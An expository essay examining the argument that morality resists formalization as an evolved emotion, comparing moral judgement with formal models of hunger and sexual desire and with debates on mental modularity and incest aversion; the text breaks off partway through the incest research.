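# The argument that morality resists formalization because it is an evolved emotion

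## The argument and the terms it uses

The argument that morality resists formalization is a position in moral psychology and metaethics. It seeks to explain why philosophers, who have been trying since Plato, still have no system of principles that yields the moral judgements people find convincing. A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, person or state of affairs is right, wrong, good or bad. Supporters of the argument think these judgements come from an evolved emotional mechanism, much as the wish to eat comes from hunger. Natural selection shaped the mechanism through its effects on survival and reproduction, and a set of reactions can serve those ends well without being consistent. There may therefore be no principle behind the reactions for philosophers to find.

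Nobody has written the canonical version. Writers on the evolution of morality each defend parts of it, and some who accept the early steps reject the conclusion. In order, the steps are these:

1. Natural selection built a specialized mechanism for moral judgement.
2. The output of this mechanism is feeling.
3. The reasons people give for their moral judgements mostly come afterwards.
4. A mechanism of this kind need not follow any simple, consistent principle.
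5. So no formal system of ethics will capture moral judgement.

Joshua Greene's Princeton philosophy dissertation, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth about Morality* (2002), comes closest to defending all five. Greene was also doing brain-imaging research in Princeton's psychology department, and the dissertation mixes philosophy and psychology freely.

### Who holds which premise

A loose form of premise 1 has wide support. The philosopher Michael Ruse, writing in The New Atlantis in 2017, argues that cooperation often benefits those who cooperate, since half a cake is better than none, and that selection therefore favoured people disposed to help one another. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom Greene quotes at length, compares morality to language, as an adaptation for social life that needs a particular culture to shape it.

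The strict form of the premise is about a module, a mental mechanism that is specialized for one kind of problem and works automatically, largely unaffected by the person's other beliefs. Supporters disagree about how many such mechanisms there are. The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Can a General Deontic Logic Capture the Facts of Human Moral Reasoning?*, argue for several, because trading favours, raising children, handling rivals and avoiding hazards are different problems, and a mechanism that is good at one will tend to be bad at another. Greene has in mind a single capacity from which children develop different moral senses in different places. There may also be no moral mechanism at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes the view that moral judgement is a by-product of general intelligence and the ability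 to reflect. On this view, selection favoured those traits, and moral judgement came along with them.

The feelings in premise 2 are moral emotions, such as guilt, indignation or disgust, through which a person approves or disapproves of conduct. Greene's best-known illustration uses two cases about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people accept hitting a switch that sends the trolley onto another track, where it kills one person, but most reject pushing a large stranger into its path to stop it, although the number of deaths is the same. Drawing on brain scans, Greene argues that people judge the cases differently because the thought of pushing sets off a strong negative feeling and the thought of hitting the switch does not.

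Greene thinks that people at the switch have no feeling to settle the matter, so they apply a simple rule and save the greater number. This moral judgement does not come from an emotion, and Greene grants in a footnote that a psychology of reasoning may describe it accurately. So even on Greene's account, premise 2 is true of most moral judgements but not all.

Premise 3 comes from Haidt's *Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (2001). An intuition is a judgement that appears in the mind without conscious steps of reasoning. Post hoc reasoning produces reasons after the judgement, to defend it. Haidt proposes that intuitions come first and that most moral reasoning is post hoc. Cosmides and Tooby point out that if human brains contain programs that generate moral intuitions, then so do the brains of moral philosophers.

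Greene applies the charge to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. Rawls has them choose by a rule that gives absolute priority to the worst-off position. Greene replies that a self-interested person following this rule would prefer a society in which everyone is very badly off to one in which a single person is slightly worse off than that and everyone else is extremely well off. Greene suspects that Rawls adopted the rule because it delivered the egalitarian result he already wanted. He may be right, but a published book is poor evidence of the order in which its author developed his ideas. Greene also allows exceptions, among them Peter Singer's case for changing how people treat animals, which starts from a general principle and reaches a conclusion that conflicts with common opinion.

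Premise 4 is the main link between the psychology and the conclusion, and Greene supports it with three common intuitions. Many people think it is wrong for parents to let their infant die, many think abortion is permissible, and most think it is acceptable to eat pigs. Each intuition makes evolutionary sense on its own. Letting one's child die is usually bad for one's genes, safe abortion did not exist when human instincts were forming, and pigs are a source of food. But the obvious principles don't justify all three. A principle based on intelligence or sentience would permit abortion but give pigs some protection, because a pig is more like an infant than a fetus is in these respects. A principle based on the potential to become a person would permit eating pigs but rule out abortion.

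The example is a little weaker than it looks. It is a problem only for someone who has all three intuitions, and many opponents of abortion and many vegetarians do not. A rule that protects every human being from birth onwards, and nobody else, would also fit all three. But that rule gives odd results elsewhere, such as for late abortions or intelligent beings of another species, and it doesn't explain why birth should matter so much. Greene wants a rule that fits all our moral verdicts, not just some, and that also looks like a reason for them.

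Cosmides and Tooby reach premise 4 by analyzing the word "ought". The rules "if you borrow the car, you must fill the tank" and "if you handle this gas, you must wear a mask" both state obligations, but only the first also gives someone an entitlement, since the car's owner is entitled to a full tank. Cosmides and Tooby suspect that the mind has two concepts for this one word, one for social exchange and one for precautions, each with its own rules of inference, and they give each concept its own symbol.

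The philosopher Stephen Stich (2006), in *Is Morality an Elegant Machine or a Kludge?*, suspects that morality is closer to a kludge, a clumsy assembly of parts that works well enough, than to an "elegant machine". The elegant machine would be an integrated set of moral rules, innate in its main features, which natural selection favoured because the rules were useful. His hunch is that morality is more like a hodgepodge of mechanisms, often in competition, that get much of their content from the surrounding culture. Edge's short essay *Hodgepodge Morality* similarly describes the moral sense as a loose collection of intuitions, rules of thumb and emotional responses.

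Stich's kludge view supports premise 4 well but fits poorly with premise 1. It holds that many central features of morality are evolutionary accidents, and that some of the machinery behind them, such as disgust, existed before there were any norms for it to influence. The more of a hodgepodge morality is, the less reason there is to say that selection built a specialized mechanism for it. A defender of the whole argument has to hold both that selection built something for moral judgement and that the result is a mess. This is possible, but evidence for one claim often counts against the other.

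Premise 4 also doesn't establish the conclusion, because a mechanism that *need not* follow a simple principle might still follow one. Greene argues that this is unlikely, since principles can organize people's intuitions only as far as selection and undirected cultural change happened to organize them already, and he doubts that they did. Cosmides and Tooby conclude more narrowly that a deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission, "may be doomed" if it is meant to be both fully general and true to how people reason. They recommend separate logics, each valid within one area of life, which amounts to formalizing morality in pieces.

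Greene does not give up on principles either. The dissertation ends by recommending utilitarianism, the theory that one should produce the best overall consequences for everyone, as a framework for settling public questions. Greene does not recommend it as a faithful record of what people feel, and does not think it is true. The word "capture" in the argument's conclusion therefore matters, because one can adopt a formal ethics without supposing that it captures anything.

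### Where the argument comes from

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral distinctions come from sentiment, not reason. Ruse quotes a passage in which Hume observes that a man loves his children better than his nephews, his nephews better than his cousins and his cousins better than strangers, and that people rank their duties in the same order: "Our sense of duty always follows the common and natural course of our passions." Greene borrows Hume's idea that the mind "gilds or stains" the world with its own reactions, so that a person who feels disapproval seems to see wrongness in the act. Hume's account supplies premise 2 and part of premise 3, but he had no theory of where the passions came from.

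In *Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that a social animal that became as intelligent as humans would not necessarily acquire the human moral sense. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The bees would still have a sense of right and wrong, just as different animals have some sense of beauty but admire very different things. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making the brutality of bees moral. Darwin's passage adds to Hume the idea that moral sentiments depend on a species' way of life, so intelligent bees and humans could reason equally well and still systematize opposite verdicts.

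The Finnish philosopher and anthropologist Edward Westermarck made the emotional view into a theory of moral concepts. In the Gifford lecture *Subjectivism*, Brand Blanshard places him between Hume and the emotivists. Hume held that to call an act right is to say that people generally have a certain feeling about it, while the emotivists held that calling an act right asserts nothing and only expresses a feeling. Westermarck held that the concept of wrongness generalizes the speaker's own tendency to disapprove. In his account, people take wrongness for a quality of the act because they readily project their experiences onto objects, because their neighbours agree with them, and because parents, teachers and churches back the rules with their authority.

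Westermarck concluded that ethics as a science of what people ought to do has no subject matter and should give way to psychology and anthropology. That is close to the conclusion in step 5, but Westermarck reaches it without premise 4. His objection would stand even if everyone's moral feelings followed one tidy principle, because that principle would still only summarize feelings and would not be a truth about right and wrong.

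The biologist Edward O. Wilson traces the emotions to control centres in the hypothalamus and limbic system in the first chapter of *Sociobiology* (1975), quoted in FlexPub's *Human Sociobiology*. He adds that ethical philosophers consult these emotions to intuit the standards of good and evil. Near the end of the book, he again says that philosophers find the rules of duty by "consulting the emotive centers of their own hypothalamic-limbic system", as quoted in The Art and Popular Culture Encyclopedia's *Sociobiology*. The comparison between morality and appetite gets much of its appeal from the fact that the hypothalamus also regulates eating and sexual behaviour. This shared anatomy is weak evidence, because the hypothalamus regulates body temperature too, and nobody concludes from this that moral judgement works like temperature regulation.

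Wilson proposed that the time had perhaps come to take ethics out of the hands of philosophers for a while and "biologicize" it. Protesters shouted down his talks, and one emptied a can of water over him at a conference in 1978. Klenk's textbook chapter, *Evolutionary Ethics*, interprets Wilson's rhetoric as the more modest claim that scholars should study ethics as they study other social, psychological and biological phenomena. Wilson also used a thought experiment similar to Darwin's about bees. In his Tanner lecture, *Comparative Social Theory*, he imagined a termite civilization to argue that human morality is a tiny part of the range of possible moralities.

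### Two things "formalization" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "morality". In the empirical sense, morality is something people do and feel, and scientists can ask what causes it. In the normative sense, morality is the way people ought to live, whether or not anyone lives that way. Formalizing morality can therefore mean giving a formal account of what people do and feel, or of how they ought to live.

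A descriptive formalization is a precise model that predicts what people feel, choose or judge. For example, a model of eating might use the hours since a person's last meal, the size of that meal and the smell of food in the room to estimate the probability that the person eats within the next half hour. If people regularly eat when the model gives a low probability, the model is wrong and its author should change it.

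A normative formalization is a set of explicit principles from which correct moral verdicts are supposed to follow. It can be a single principle, such as "When only one of two groups can be saved, save the larger." If rescuers usually save the group that contains their own relatives, that doesn't refute the principle, because its defender can answer that the rescuers did wrong.

The same words can describe moral judgements or prescribe them. Greene uses "save the greater number" to describe what people do at the trolley switch, while a utilitarian uses it to tell them what they should do. Moral philosophers also move between these uses. Stich recalls that Rawls compared at least the first stage of moral philosophy to grammar. A linguist looks for rules that sort sentences as a native speaker would, and a moral philosopher looks for principles that, combined with a person's beliefs about the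 facts, would lead that person to the judgements they actually make. This project is descriptive at first, but it becomes normative when the philosopher uses the principles to correct judgements that do not fit them.

Deontic logicians have also conflated the two, according to Cosmides and Tooby, who want a logic of obligation to meet both goals. They argue that a calculus that violates people's intuitions will never guide anyone beyond a small circle of specialists. In his reply, *Ought we to abandon a domain-general treatment of "ought"?*, the philosopher Ron Mallon sums up their advice as a warning that the search for a single logic of "ought" is "probably fruitless" as a description of how people reason, and "probably pointless" because even a successful general logic would not do what they want.

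All four premises of the argument are about morality in the empirical sense, that is, where moral judgements come from and what the mechanism behind them is like. To conclude that *normative* formalization fails, one must also assume that a correct ethics has to agree with people's intuitions. Many ethicists do assume this. Greene notes that they treat intuitions about particular cases as the data a theory must account for. But a philosopher willing to overrule intuitions, as Singer often is, can accept premises 1 to 4 and still try to formalize normative ethics.

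### The puzzle of hunger

Hunger is a feeling and a drive, an internal state that pushes an animal towards a kind of behaviour. It evolved, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists appetites for food and sex among the plainest examples of psychological adaptations. So the first two premises hold for hunger at least as well as for morality. Yet researchers write equations for hunger and test them against what animals and people eat, so being evolved and felt cannot be what makes morality resist formalization.

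The other premises help less than one would hope. People can be wrong about why they ate something, but others can still predict their meals. Premise 3 is a reason not to rely on people's own explanations when looking for the pattern in their judgements, but not a reason to think there is no pattern. Premise 4 applies to hunger too, since nothing in hunger's evolutionary history guaranteed that it would follow a simple principle. The argument needs some further difference between hunger and morality, and there are two plausible candidates.

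People expect moral judgments to be correct in a way that nobody expects of hunger. Greene illustrates the difference with sexual attraction. To a lustful baboon, another baboon presumably just looks sexy, as if sexiness were a property out in the world, when it actually depends on the mind of the admirer. Greene thinks moral wrongness is like this. But two people who disagree about whether someone is sexy can agree that one of them feels it, the other doesn't, "and that's all there is to it". People who disagree about torture won't leave it there, at least if they are moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone feels or thinks about them. Ruse makes the same observation when he says, borrowing a word from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, that people "objectify" morality. He adds an evolutionary reason for this. If people saw no foundation under morality, they would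 begin to ignore it, and cooperation would break down.

If this is the difference, morality may be no harder to *predict* than hunger. It would resist only normative formalization, which nobody has tried with hunger. Nobody looks for a principle that makes a person's hungers over a year consistent, or thinks that a craving for salt on Monday contradicts a craving for sugar on Tuesday. Nutritionists do have theories of what people ought to eat, but they judge a diet by its effects on health and feel no obligation to agree with anyone's appetite, whereas most moral philosophers feel obliged to agree with moral intuition most of the time.

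The other possibility is that the moral mechanism is harder to describe. Hunger has a fairly narrow function, keeping an animal fed, and researchers can measure much of what drives it in a laboratory. A moral judgement can depend on what someone did and meant to do, who was related to whom, an old promise, and the society in which the person judging grew up. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, several systems with different rules produce these judgements, and if Stich is right, the systems compete. But complexity alone does not prevent formalization in principle. Language also varies between cultures and depends on what its speakers learned as children, and linguists have written detailed grammars for it. This is why Rawls was drawn to the comparison between morality and grammar, and why Stich, who doubts that moral judgement has a comparable set of underlying rules, argues against it.

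Both explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations. If complexity is the obstacle, models of moral judgement should do clearly worse than models of eating, and should improve as researchers measure more of what goes into a judgement. If the obstacle is the demand for correctness, better models will not remove it, because even if a psychologist could predict every moral verdict a person will ever give, the person could still ask whether each one was right.

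## How hunger and sexual desire are modelled

The argument compares moral judgement with hunger and sexual desire, so it matters how well researchers can model those drives. They have modelled hunger far better than sexual desire.

### The homeostatic model of hunger

Formal models of hunger usually start from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood glucose within narrow bounds. In the 1940s and 1950s the dominant theory of motivation in psychology was Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory. Hull held that a departure from the body's ideal state creates a need, that the need produces a drive, and that animals find whatever reduces the drive rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave the idea a formula:

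D = ( Σ |hᵢ∗ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

Each hᵢ is the present level of one quantity the body regulates, such as glucose or water, and hᵢ∗ is its set point, the ideal level. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, so 10 units too many is as bad as 10 too few. The drive, D, is the m-th root of the sum (Σ) of the gaps, each raised to the power n. The modeller chooses n and m, which determine how steeply the drive climbs as the gaps widen. If both are 2, D is the straight-line distance between the present levels and their set points, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in their review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. The reward from a meal is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

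Suppose that energy is the only regulated quantity, that n and m are both 1, and that the set point is 100. The drive is then |h∗ − h|. An animal at 80 has a drive of 20. A meal worth 15 takes it to 95 and lowers the drive to 5, so the reward is 15. If the animal then eats the same meal again, it goes past the set point to 110 and the drive rises from 5 to 10, so the reward is −5.

A flaw in this simple version is that a snack that closes the gap by 5 brings a reward of 5 however hungry the animal is. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m, and both larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of the gap. The same snack now brings a reward of 175 to an animal with a gap of 20 (400 − 225), but only 75 to one with a gap of 10 (100 − 25). Rats behave in roughly this way. When each new pellet takes more lever presses than the last, hungrier rats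 keep pressing for longer before they give up.

With the same choice of n and m, one need can reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose a bite of food shrinks the hunger gap from 2 to 1. If the animal isn't thirsty, the drive falls from 4 to 1 and the reward is 3. If it also has a thirst gap of 3, the drive falls only from about 9.8 to 9.1, and the reward for the same bite is about 0.8. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus. The model also implies caution, since one gap of 10 produces a drive of 100, while ten separate gaps of 1 produce 10 in total.

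An animal still has to learn where food is and how to get it. Keramati and Gutkin model this with reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning from past rewards which actions to repeat. They prove that an animal that maximizes these rewards also minimizes its deviations from the set point, provided that it discounts later rewards, giving them less weight. Without discounting, the gains and losses along the way cancel and the total reward depends only on the first and last states, so an animal that starved for a week and then ate its fill would collect as much reward as one that ate straight away.

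Adding learning also answers an old objection to Hull, that animals often act before they have any deficit. In one experiment, animals received a cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learn the same response, because warming up early keeps the total deviation smaller.

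Another objection is that food injected into a vein reduces the deficit but does not work as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates from taste and smell what a food will do for the body, and computes the reward from this estimate. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key when it put water in their mouths, but not when it put the same amount directly into their stomachs. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes as if it contained energy.

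To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a further term, T, to the reward from very palatable food, whatever the animal's state. In the example above, the second meal had a reward of −5. If the food is delicious and T is 8, the reward becomes 3, so the animal eats and ends up at 110. A third meal would have a reward of −15 + 8 = −7, so the animal stops there, 10 units above its set point. This is a reasonable model of eating tasty food when full, but the formula does not determine T for a given food, so a modeller has to find it by watching what animals eat. T is also more than a minor correction, since *Ventral pallidal GABAergic neurons control hedonic feeding and obesity* treats the pull of palatable food as a second drive, which interacts with the homeostatic one and works independently of caloric need.

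The set point is also open to doubt. Some researchers think body weight and similar quantities have no set point and settle where opposing influences balance, as the water level in a lake does. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a system can always be redescribed as one with a set point. If they are right, the equations still apply, but their fit is not evidence that the body contains a set point.

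### The neurons that make mice eat

Researchers can compare the model of hunger with the activity of particular brain cells. AgRP neurons, which are cells in the hypothalamus, become more active during fasting. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), light that activated only 800 of these cells made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice needed no training, and they ate rather than drank. They ate more when the light reached more cells or stayed on longer. Removing the cells has given less consistent results. According to *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*, adult mice without them ate less or even stopped eating in some studies but not in others.

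The activity of these cells is not simply the drive in the formula, which should fall gradually as a meal enters the body. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded the activity in awake mice through an optical fibre. When they gave a pellet of chow to mice that had fasted overnight, the signal fell by 37% within five minutes, and on average 96% of the change came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54%, and it also lowered the signal in well-fed mice, which did not respond to chow. When they took the food away after two minutes, the activity rose again, though about ten times more slowly than it had fallen.

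These results rule out a pure deficit model of the cells. Seeing a pellet without eating it changes their activity but leaves the mouse just as short of energy, so |h∗ − h| stays the same.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, repaired the model by adding a forecast. They define need as the current deficit plus the change in it that the animal can predict from what it perceives. If h is 80 and a meal worth 15 comes into view, need falls from 20 to 5 before the animal eats. If someone locks the meal away, need goes back up to 20. Need defined this way cannot trigger eating, because it drops just as the animal reaches the food. Kim and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, motivation, which builds up from need over time once food is accessible and also decays. The animal acts when motivation crosses a threshold.

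They then fitted both quantities to recordings from mice. AgRP activity followed need, while the activity of another group of cells, in the lateral hypothalamus, followed motivation. Each test used only about four to six mice. In the simpler tests, inverted need explained the lateral hypothalamus activity just as well as motivation did. Only a longer test, in which mice reached the food, ate it and then lost access to it, distinguished between the two explanations.

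Forecasts can also make an animal hungrier. In *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025) took food away from mice at the start of the night, when they normally eat. AgRP activity rose within an hour, although an hour without food did not significantly change blood levels of ghrelin, insulin or leptin, the hormones that signal the body's energy supply to the brain. AgRP activity also follows a daily rhythm that peaks at the usual time of the first meal, according to *Acute and circadian feedforward regulation of agouti-related peptide hunger neurons* (2025).

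Hunger neurons go quiet before a meal, but their earlier activity can still make an animal eat. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*. They used light to stimulate the cells in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then switched the light off and offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as after an overnight fast. Even one minute of stimulation raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and delaying the food by half an hour weakened the effect only modestly. The same procedure with cells that control thirst did not affect later drinking, so a model of hunger cannot be applied unchanged even to thirst.

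The lasting effect probably works by making food more attractive. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, while they activated AgRP neurons in mice. Activation did not raise the average dopamine level when no food was present, but it made the response to chow much larger than usual and the response to cocaine smaller. The response to a new chocolate-flavoured pellet was modest at first and much stronger once the mice knew it. The researchers conclude that hunger is unpleasant in itself but makes eating far more rewarding, which is close to what the formula implies when n is larger than m.

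Eating is harder to predict in humans than in mice. *Ingestive Behavior and Precision Nutrition* describes how culture influences when people eat, how often, and how large their portions are. According to *Conceptual Framework for Nutritional Psychology as a New Field of Research*, children in Mexican households tend to come to like spicier food than other children in the United States, and people who grow up eating insects or fermented fish may treasure dishes that most others find repulsive. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* reviews the finding that people also tend to eat more in company than alone.

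A homeostatic model can account for some of this. A customary lunch hour is a cue that predicts food, and a taste acquired in childhood can go into T. But the modeller has to know the customs beforehand, because h and h∗ don't imply that one person will love fermented fish and another will find it disgusting. The formula is best at predicting how much an animal wants a food it already knows and likes.

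### Models of sexual desire

Nobody has found a bodily quantity that falls during abstinence and that sex restores, though older theories assumed something similar. According to *Sexual Pleasure Matters*, Freud described a continuously increasing tension that a man relieves by emptying the seminal vesicles. Later accounts of the sexual response also seemed to equate pleasure with the release of tension.

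Sexual motivation has something like satiety. Male rats that mate until they stop lose interest for a long time afterwards, and *Acetylcholine nicotinic receptors play a central role* links this loss to acetylcholine, another chemical messenger. In female mice, *Post-ejaculatory inhibition of female sexual drive via heterogeneous neuronal ensembles* identifies brain cells that keep motivation low after the male has ejaculated. But these findings show that mating suppresses motivation, not that a deficit grows until the animal mates.

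Many researchers now prefer incentive models, in which desire is a response to something attractive. *Women's Estrus and Extended Sexuality* contrasts the "push" of a drive with the "pull" of an incentive. In these models, internal states make an attraction stronger or weaker. A minimal version would multiply the person's responsiveness by the value of the incentive, so that there is no desire if either is zero. *Sex Differences in Sexual Motivation in Humans and Other Mammals* notes that, for humans at least, the incentive can be a fantasy and need not be physically present. *Recent Developments in Psychopharmaceutical Approaches to Treating Female Sexual Interest and Arousal* lists three conditions for desire: a working response system, a stimulus with sexual meaning, and suitable circumstances. Motivation grows as the conditions are met more fully, and fails if any is missing.

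Sexual motivation also differs from hunger in how it changes as the animal pursues its goal. *Modeling Human Sexual Motivation in Rodents* describes a feedback loop in the male rat. A sexual stimulus excites a central motivational state, which makes the rat's senses more responsive to such stimuli, and the rat meets more of them as it approaches a female. Its motivation therefore increases as it gets closer to the goal, whereas in the homeostatic model of hunger, eating reduces the motivation to eat more.

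Incentive models hold that desire depends on the value of the incentive, so they predict that the same arousal will lead to more desire for a partner in a good relationship than in a bad one. *Genital arousal and responsive desire among women* summarizes recent evidence for this: subjective arousal triggers desire for a current partner more readily in people who are satisfied with the relationship. That finding also complicates measurement. Ventura-Aquino and Ågmo (2023), in *The elusive concept of sexual motivation*, recommend measuring motivation by how intensely an animal approaches a potential mate, and in humans by the size of the genital response. But if the step from arousal to desire depends on the relationship, a measure of arousal can't by itself show how much someone wants a particular partner.

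The dual control model, which Erick Janssen and John Bancroft developed, is about differences between people. It gives each person two traits, a readiness to become aroused and a readiness to lose arousal, which *Interplay between sexual excitation and inhibition* compares to a gas pedal and a brake. Self-consciousness, fear of pregnancy or lack of trust can all press the brake. The two traits are nearly independent, so a person can have a sensitive accelerator and a sensitive brake at once. Researchers measure them with questionnaires and enter them in a statistical model, typically of this form:

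outcome = a + bE + cI + dEI

E is the excitation score, I is the inhibition score, and the researchers estimate a, b, c and d from data. The last term allows the effect of excitation to depend on the level of inhibition. *Psychometric properties of the Sexual Excitation/Sexual Inhibition Inventory for Women and Men* reports growing evidence that people with high inhibition and low excitation are more likely to have sexual dysfunctions, and that people with low inhibition and high excitation are more likely to take risks such as unprotected intercourse.

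Some of this success is less impressive than it sounds. One of the inhibition scales measures how easily a man loses arousal because he fears failing at sex. *Sexual Inhibition and Sexual Excitation Scales in Men* reports that men who score high on it have more sexual problems, but their answers already come close to describing a sexual problem. The predictions are also about groups, so they give the odds that people with certain scores will take risks but are little help in predicting what one of them will do on a given evening.

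The largest omission is *whom* a person desires. Two people can have identical excitation and inhibition scores although one is attracted only to women and the other only to men. Researchers have to measure this separately, and *Deconstructing Kinsey's Scale* argues for treating attraction to women and attraction to men as two dimensions, not as opposite ends of one. Even those two numbers would not explain why someone falls for one colleague and ignores another, or why most people feel no desire for a sibling. Incentive models include all of this in the value of the incentive, but they do not derive that value from anything. Its role is much the same as that of T in the model of eating, except that sexual desire has no deficit that also contributes to it.

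### How far the contrast with morality holds

Hunger is a good example of an evolved feeling that people can formalize descriptively. Researchers can measure its causes separately from the behaviour they want to predict, so they can test their models. Recordings from AgRP neurons contradicted the pure deficit model, and a better equation replaced it. However, the successes come mostly from studies of caged rodents, and each revision has made hunger look a little more like moral judgement, because the models now have to account for expectations and past learning, and in humans for culture as well.

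Sexual desire makes a weaker contrast with morality than hunger does, because the dual control model describes the strength of desire but not its object. Few people would think that a theory of moral judgement had formalized morality if it predicted how readily a person condemns others and what makes them hold back, but not which acts they condemn. A supporter of the argument could even use sexual desire as evidence that some evolved feelings resist formalization, at least for now, so the puzzle depends mainly on hunger.

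Neither kind of model is a normative formalization, although Keramati and Gutkin call their theory normative and Kim and colleagues use the word in their title. They mean that the equations describe the best behaviour for an animal whose goal is to stay near its set point. In the example, the second meal has a reward of −5 because eating it takes the animal further from 100. It does not follow that anyone ought to stay near 100, or that a hunger striker is wrong to turn down a meal worth 15.

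## Did natural selection build a moral module?

Researchers have identified a mechanism for hunger. When they switch on 800 cells in a mouse's hypothalamus, the mouse eats. According to Premise 1 of the argument, selection built a mechanism for moral judgement too. This could mean only that selection shaped people's moral feelings, that a specialized mechanism produces those feelings, or, most ambitiously, that a single mechanism produces all of them.

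Evidence that natural selection influenced moral judgment does not establish that it built a moral module. Corpses carry disease, so selection probably shaped how people feel about dead bodies, and this may be part of why they condemn anyone who mishandles the dead. But the feeling could come from ordinary disgust, which also keeps people away from rotten meat and is not specific to morality.

### What makes something a module

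The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of this debate in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains the nine marks by which Fodor recognized a module:

1. *Domain specificity:* it deals with a narrow range of things, such as faces or the grammar of sentences.
2. *Mandatory operation:* it runs whether or not the person wants it to. An English speaker cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
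3. *Limited central access:* the person is aware of the result but not of the steps that led to it.
4. *Speed:* it takes about half a second or less.
5. *Informational encapsulation:* it cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind.
6. *Shallow outputs:* its results are simple. A visual module might deliver "dog", but not "proton".
7. *Fixed neural architecture:* it has its own circuits in the brain.
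8. *Characteristic breakdowns:* an injury can destroy it and leave other abilities intact, as when someone loses only the ability to recognize faces.
9. *Characteristic development:* it appears in children on a regular schedule, as language does.

A module must have most of these marks to an interesting degree, and encapsulation matters most. The usual example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system does not use the measurement.

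Fodor thought that perception and language are modular, but he did not think that forming beliefs or deciding what to do could be. Moral judgement also seems unlikely to be modular, since someone who sees a man grab a child and run will condemn him, but will stop on learning that the building behind them was on fire.

Defenders of moral modules can reply that the modules produce moral emotions in response to finished descriptions of social situations. Each module contains some innate information about social life and automatically responds to certain descriptions with approval or disapproval. News of the fire changes the description from "a man is abducting a child" to "a man is rescuing a child", and the module responds to the new description without containing any information about fires. Defenders of this theory accept that general intelligence plays a part in at least some conscious moral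 reasoning, and claim only that moral emotions start this reasoning and set limits to it.

The answer is a bit too convenient, because if every change of mind counts as a change in the module's input, no change of mind can be evidence against encapsulation. Better evidence for encapsulation would be a moral version of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which someone knows a fact that ought to change the feeling but the feeling stays the same.

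Evolutionary psychologists usually mean something weaker by "module". *Modularity in cognition* argues that critics of their view have failed to engage with its main point, functional specialization. In this sense a module is a mechanism with features that suit it to a particular job. It may lack many of Fodor's marks, and could, for instance, be slow or draw on a person's beliefs.

Modules in the weaker sense are easier to defend, but they give less support to the argument that morality resists formalization. If a mechanism can draw on beliefs, it might also draw on a principle, and people's moral judgements might then become more consistent as they reflected on them. An encapsulated mechanism would keep producing the same reactions however much people reflected.

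### Incest and the years spent with a sibling

Research on incest offers the closest thing to a moral Müller-Lyer illusion. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene, so selection should have favoured people who avoided sex with their siblings. People can't see who shares their genes, but Westermarck proposed in 1891 that they develop a sexual aversion to those they grew up with, which works because children who grow up together are usually siblings. He also thought this aversion was the source of people's moral objection to incest by others.

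Early tests relied on families in China and Taiwan that adopted a baby girl and raised her as a future wife for their son. Arthur Wolf found that these marriages ended in divorce more often than others and produced fewer children. His findings support Westermarck's idea about sexual aversion, but divorce records don't measure moral judgement.

In *Does morality have a biological basis?*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003) tested the moral part. They asked 186 students in California to rank how wrong 19 acts by other people were. The acts ranged from smoking marijuana to child molestation and included brother-sister marriage and consensual sex between a brother and sister. The students also reported which siblings they had lived with and for how long.

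The more years students had lived with siblings of the opposite sex before age 18, the more wrong they thought sibling incest was. The correlation was 0.29 overall and 0.40 among men with sisters, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These correlations are modest. At 0.29, years of living together account for about 8% of the variation in how students ranked sibling incest.

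The evidence counts against the explanation that siblings live together longer in traditional families, which also teach stricter morals. If that were the cause, years spent with a *same-sex* sibling should predict condemnation too, but that correlation was only 0.01. Controlling for the parents' attitudes to sex did not weaken the result either. Genetic relatedness stopped predicting condemnation once the researchers controlled for years of living together.

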